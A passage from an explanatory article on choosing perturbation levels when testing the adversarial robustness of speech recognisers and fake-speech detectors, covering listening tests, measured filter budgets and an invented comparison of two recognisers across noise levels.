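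One study chose each attack's settings using three learned quality scores, DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS. It discarded any setting that scored below 2.5 on any of them and kept the most damaging of the rest. This sets a minimum quality but doesn't make the attacks equally noticeable. Clean speech had a UTMOS score of 3.76, the resynthesised attack 3.59, PGD 3.31, and PGD with momentum 2.52. The minimum also did little to limit PGD, whose chosen setting had the largest peak bound tested, 0.02.

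The paper's listening test is better evidence. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs of clean and perturbed clips indistinguishable, and found no significant distortion in 92% of the perturbed clips heard alone. The paper reports no results for identical pairs, so it's hard to say how good 86% is. Qin's listeners judged only 85% of identical pairs to be identical, but a different group might have been less suspicious. The volunteers also transcribed the perturbed speech with a WER of 5.47%, so the words were still clear to people.

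Resynthesis needs its own control, equivalent to random noise in a test of added perturbations, because the network that generates the waveform might degrade the speech by itself. Without the part of the search that targeted the recogniser, the WER was 6.6%, close to the 4.75% for clean speech. The full attack raised it to 75.43%.

### Choosing a level for the purpose

Park and colleagues recommend first deciding which changes a system has to tolerate, then choosing where to apply the perturbation and how to measure it. The right size for the perturbation also depends on which changes the system has to tolerate.

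To find failures caused by changes that people wouldn't notice, the tester can start with a masking limit, play a few perturbed clips to listeners, and lower the limit until they do little better than guessing which clips were perturbed. This listening test should include quiet clips, long pauses, and the strongest perturbations the search produces, since a weak search may leave much of the budget unused. Fixing the limit before the main test prevents the tester from choosing whichever limit makes the model look best. Without a listening test, 40 dB is a more cautious choice than 20 dB, but some people may still hear the change.

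A budget based on plausible recording conditions may allow perfectly audible perturbations, as long as people can still recognise the sound. The budget should come from measurements. For example, a tester could record the same clips with 20 microphones and measure how much each one raises or lowers every frequency band. If 19 of them stay within 3 dB, a limit of ±3 dB covers most of the microphones. A search within that limit finds the worst filter, while testing random or measured filters shows how often failures occur. Ordinary PGD noise is unsuitable at any level because no microphone would produce it by chance.

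Training perturbations don't have to be inaudible or realistic, so the tester can choose their size by the results on separate clean and perturbed validation data. Nafez and colleagues, for example, trained with louder perturbations than they used for testing. The perturbation's shape matters too. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (2026) found that one short filter made a standard fake-speech detector get more than a third of its real-world decisions wrong. Training with a small set of worst-case filters protected the detector better on real-world recordings than training with random filters of the same energy, with about the same amount of computation.

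The detector lost some accuracy on unfiltered speech, and the experiment covered only one detector. A simpler option may be to pick the saved version of the standard detector that does best on unfamiliar kinds of fake speech. In the validation study, this version was about as robust, but the researchers have yet to confirm the result on the test data.

*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026), also on detecting fake audio, used a single fixed setting for its log-mel perturbations during training, chosen because it was stable. This avoids training a separate model at each perturbation size, but it leaves open whether a smaller perturbation would have protected the detector equally well.

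### Why one level isn't enough

The ranking of two models can change with the perturbation level. In the experiment by Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues, the more damaging of two searches added 51 points to wav2vec 2.0's WER at 20 dB and 47 to WavLM's. At 30 dB, it added 10 and 14, so wav2vec 2.0 went from slightly worse to slightly better. Under the less damaging search, wav2vec 2.0 did better at every level, so a tester who used only that search would have missed the change.

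In this invented example, recognisers A and B both have a WER of 4% on clean speech. A tester perturbs speech with PGD and white noise at three levels, and asks listeners to tell perturbed clips from clean ones in an ABX test.

| SNR | A under PGD | B under PGD | A in white noise | B in white noise | ABX score for PGD clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 8% | 21% | 4% | 4% | 52% |
| 30 dB | 33% | 36% | 4% | 4% | 74% |
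| 20 dB | 86% | 55% | 5% | 9% | 97% |

A did better at 40 dB and B did better at 20 dB, so reporting only one of these results would hide the difference. In the listening tests, people could easily hear the perturbations at 20 dB but hardly did better than guessing at 40 dB. A is therefore the better choice against changes that go unnoticed, while B is better against an attacker who doesn't mind being heard.

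The white noise results matter to someone who only wants a recogniser for noisy rooms. Neither model has much trouble with random noise at 20 dB, and A does slightly better. B's large lead under PGD at that level is therefore a poor reason to choose it. Recordings from the rooms would be a better test.

Testing several levels can also reveal a weak search. Hussain and colleagues report that raising the peak limit didn't always make their attack more successful, which suggests that the search was missing perturbations. A search can still miss perturbations when the curve rises smoothly. In the invented example, A may look strong at 40 dB only because PGD missed its weaknesses there, so the tester should try a different loss at that level before choosing A.
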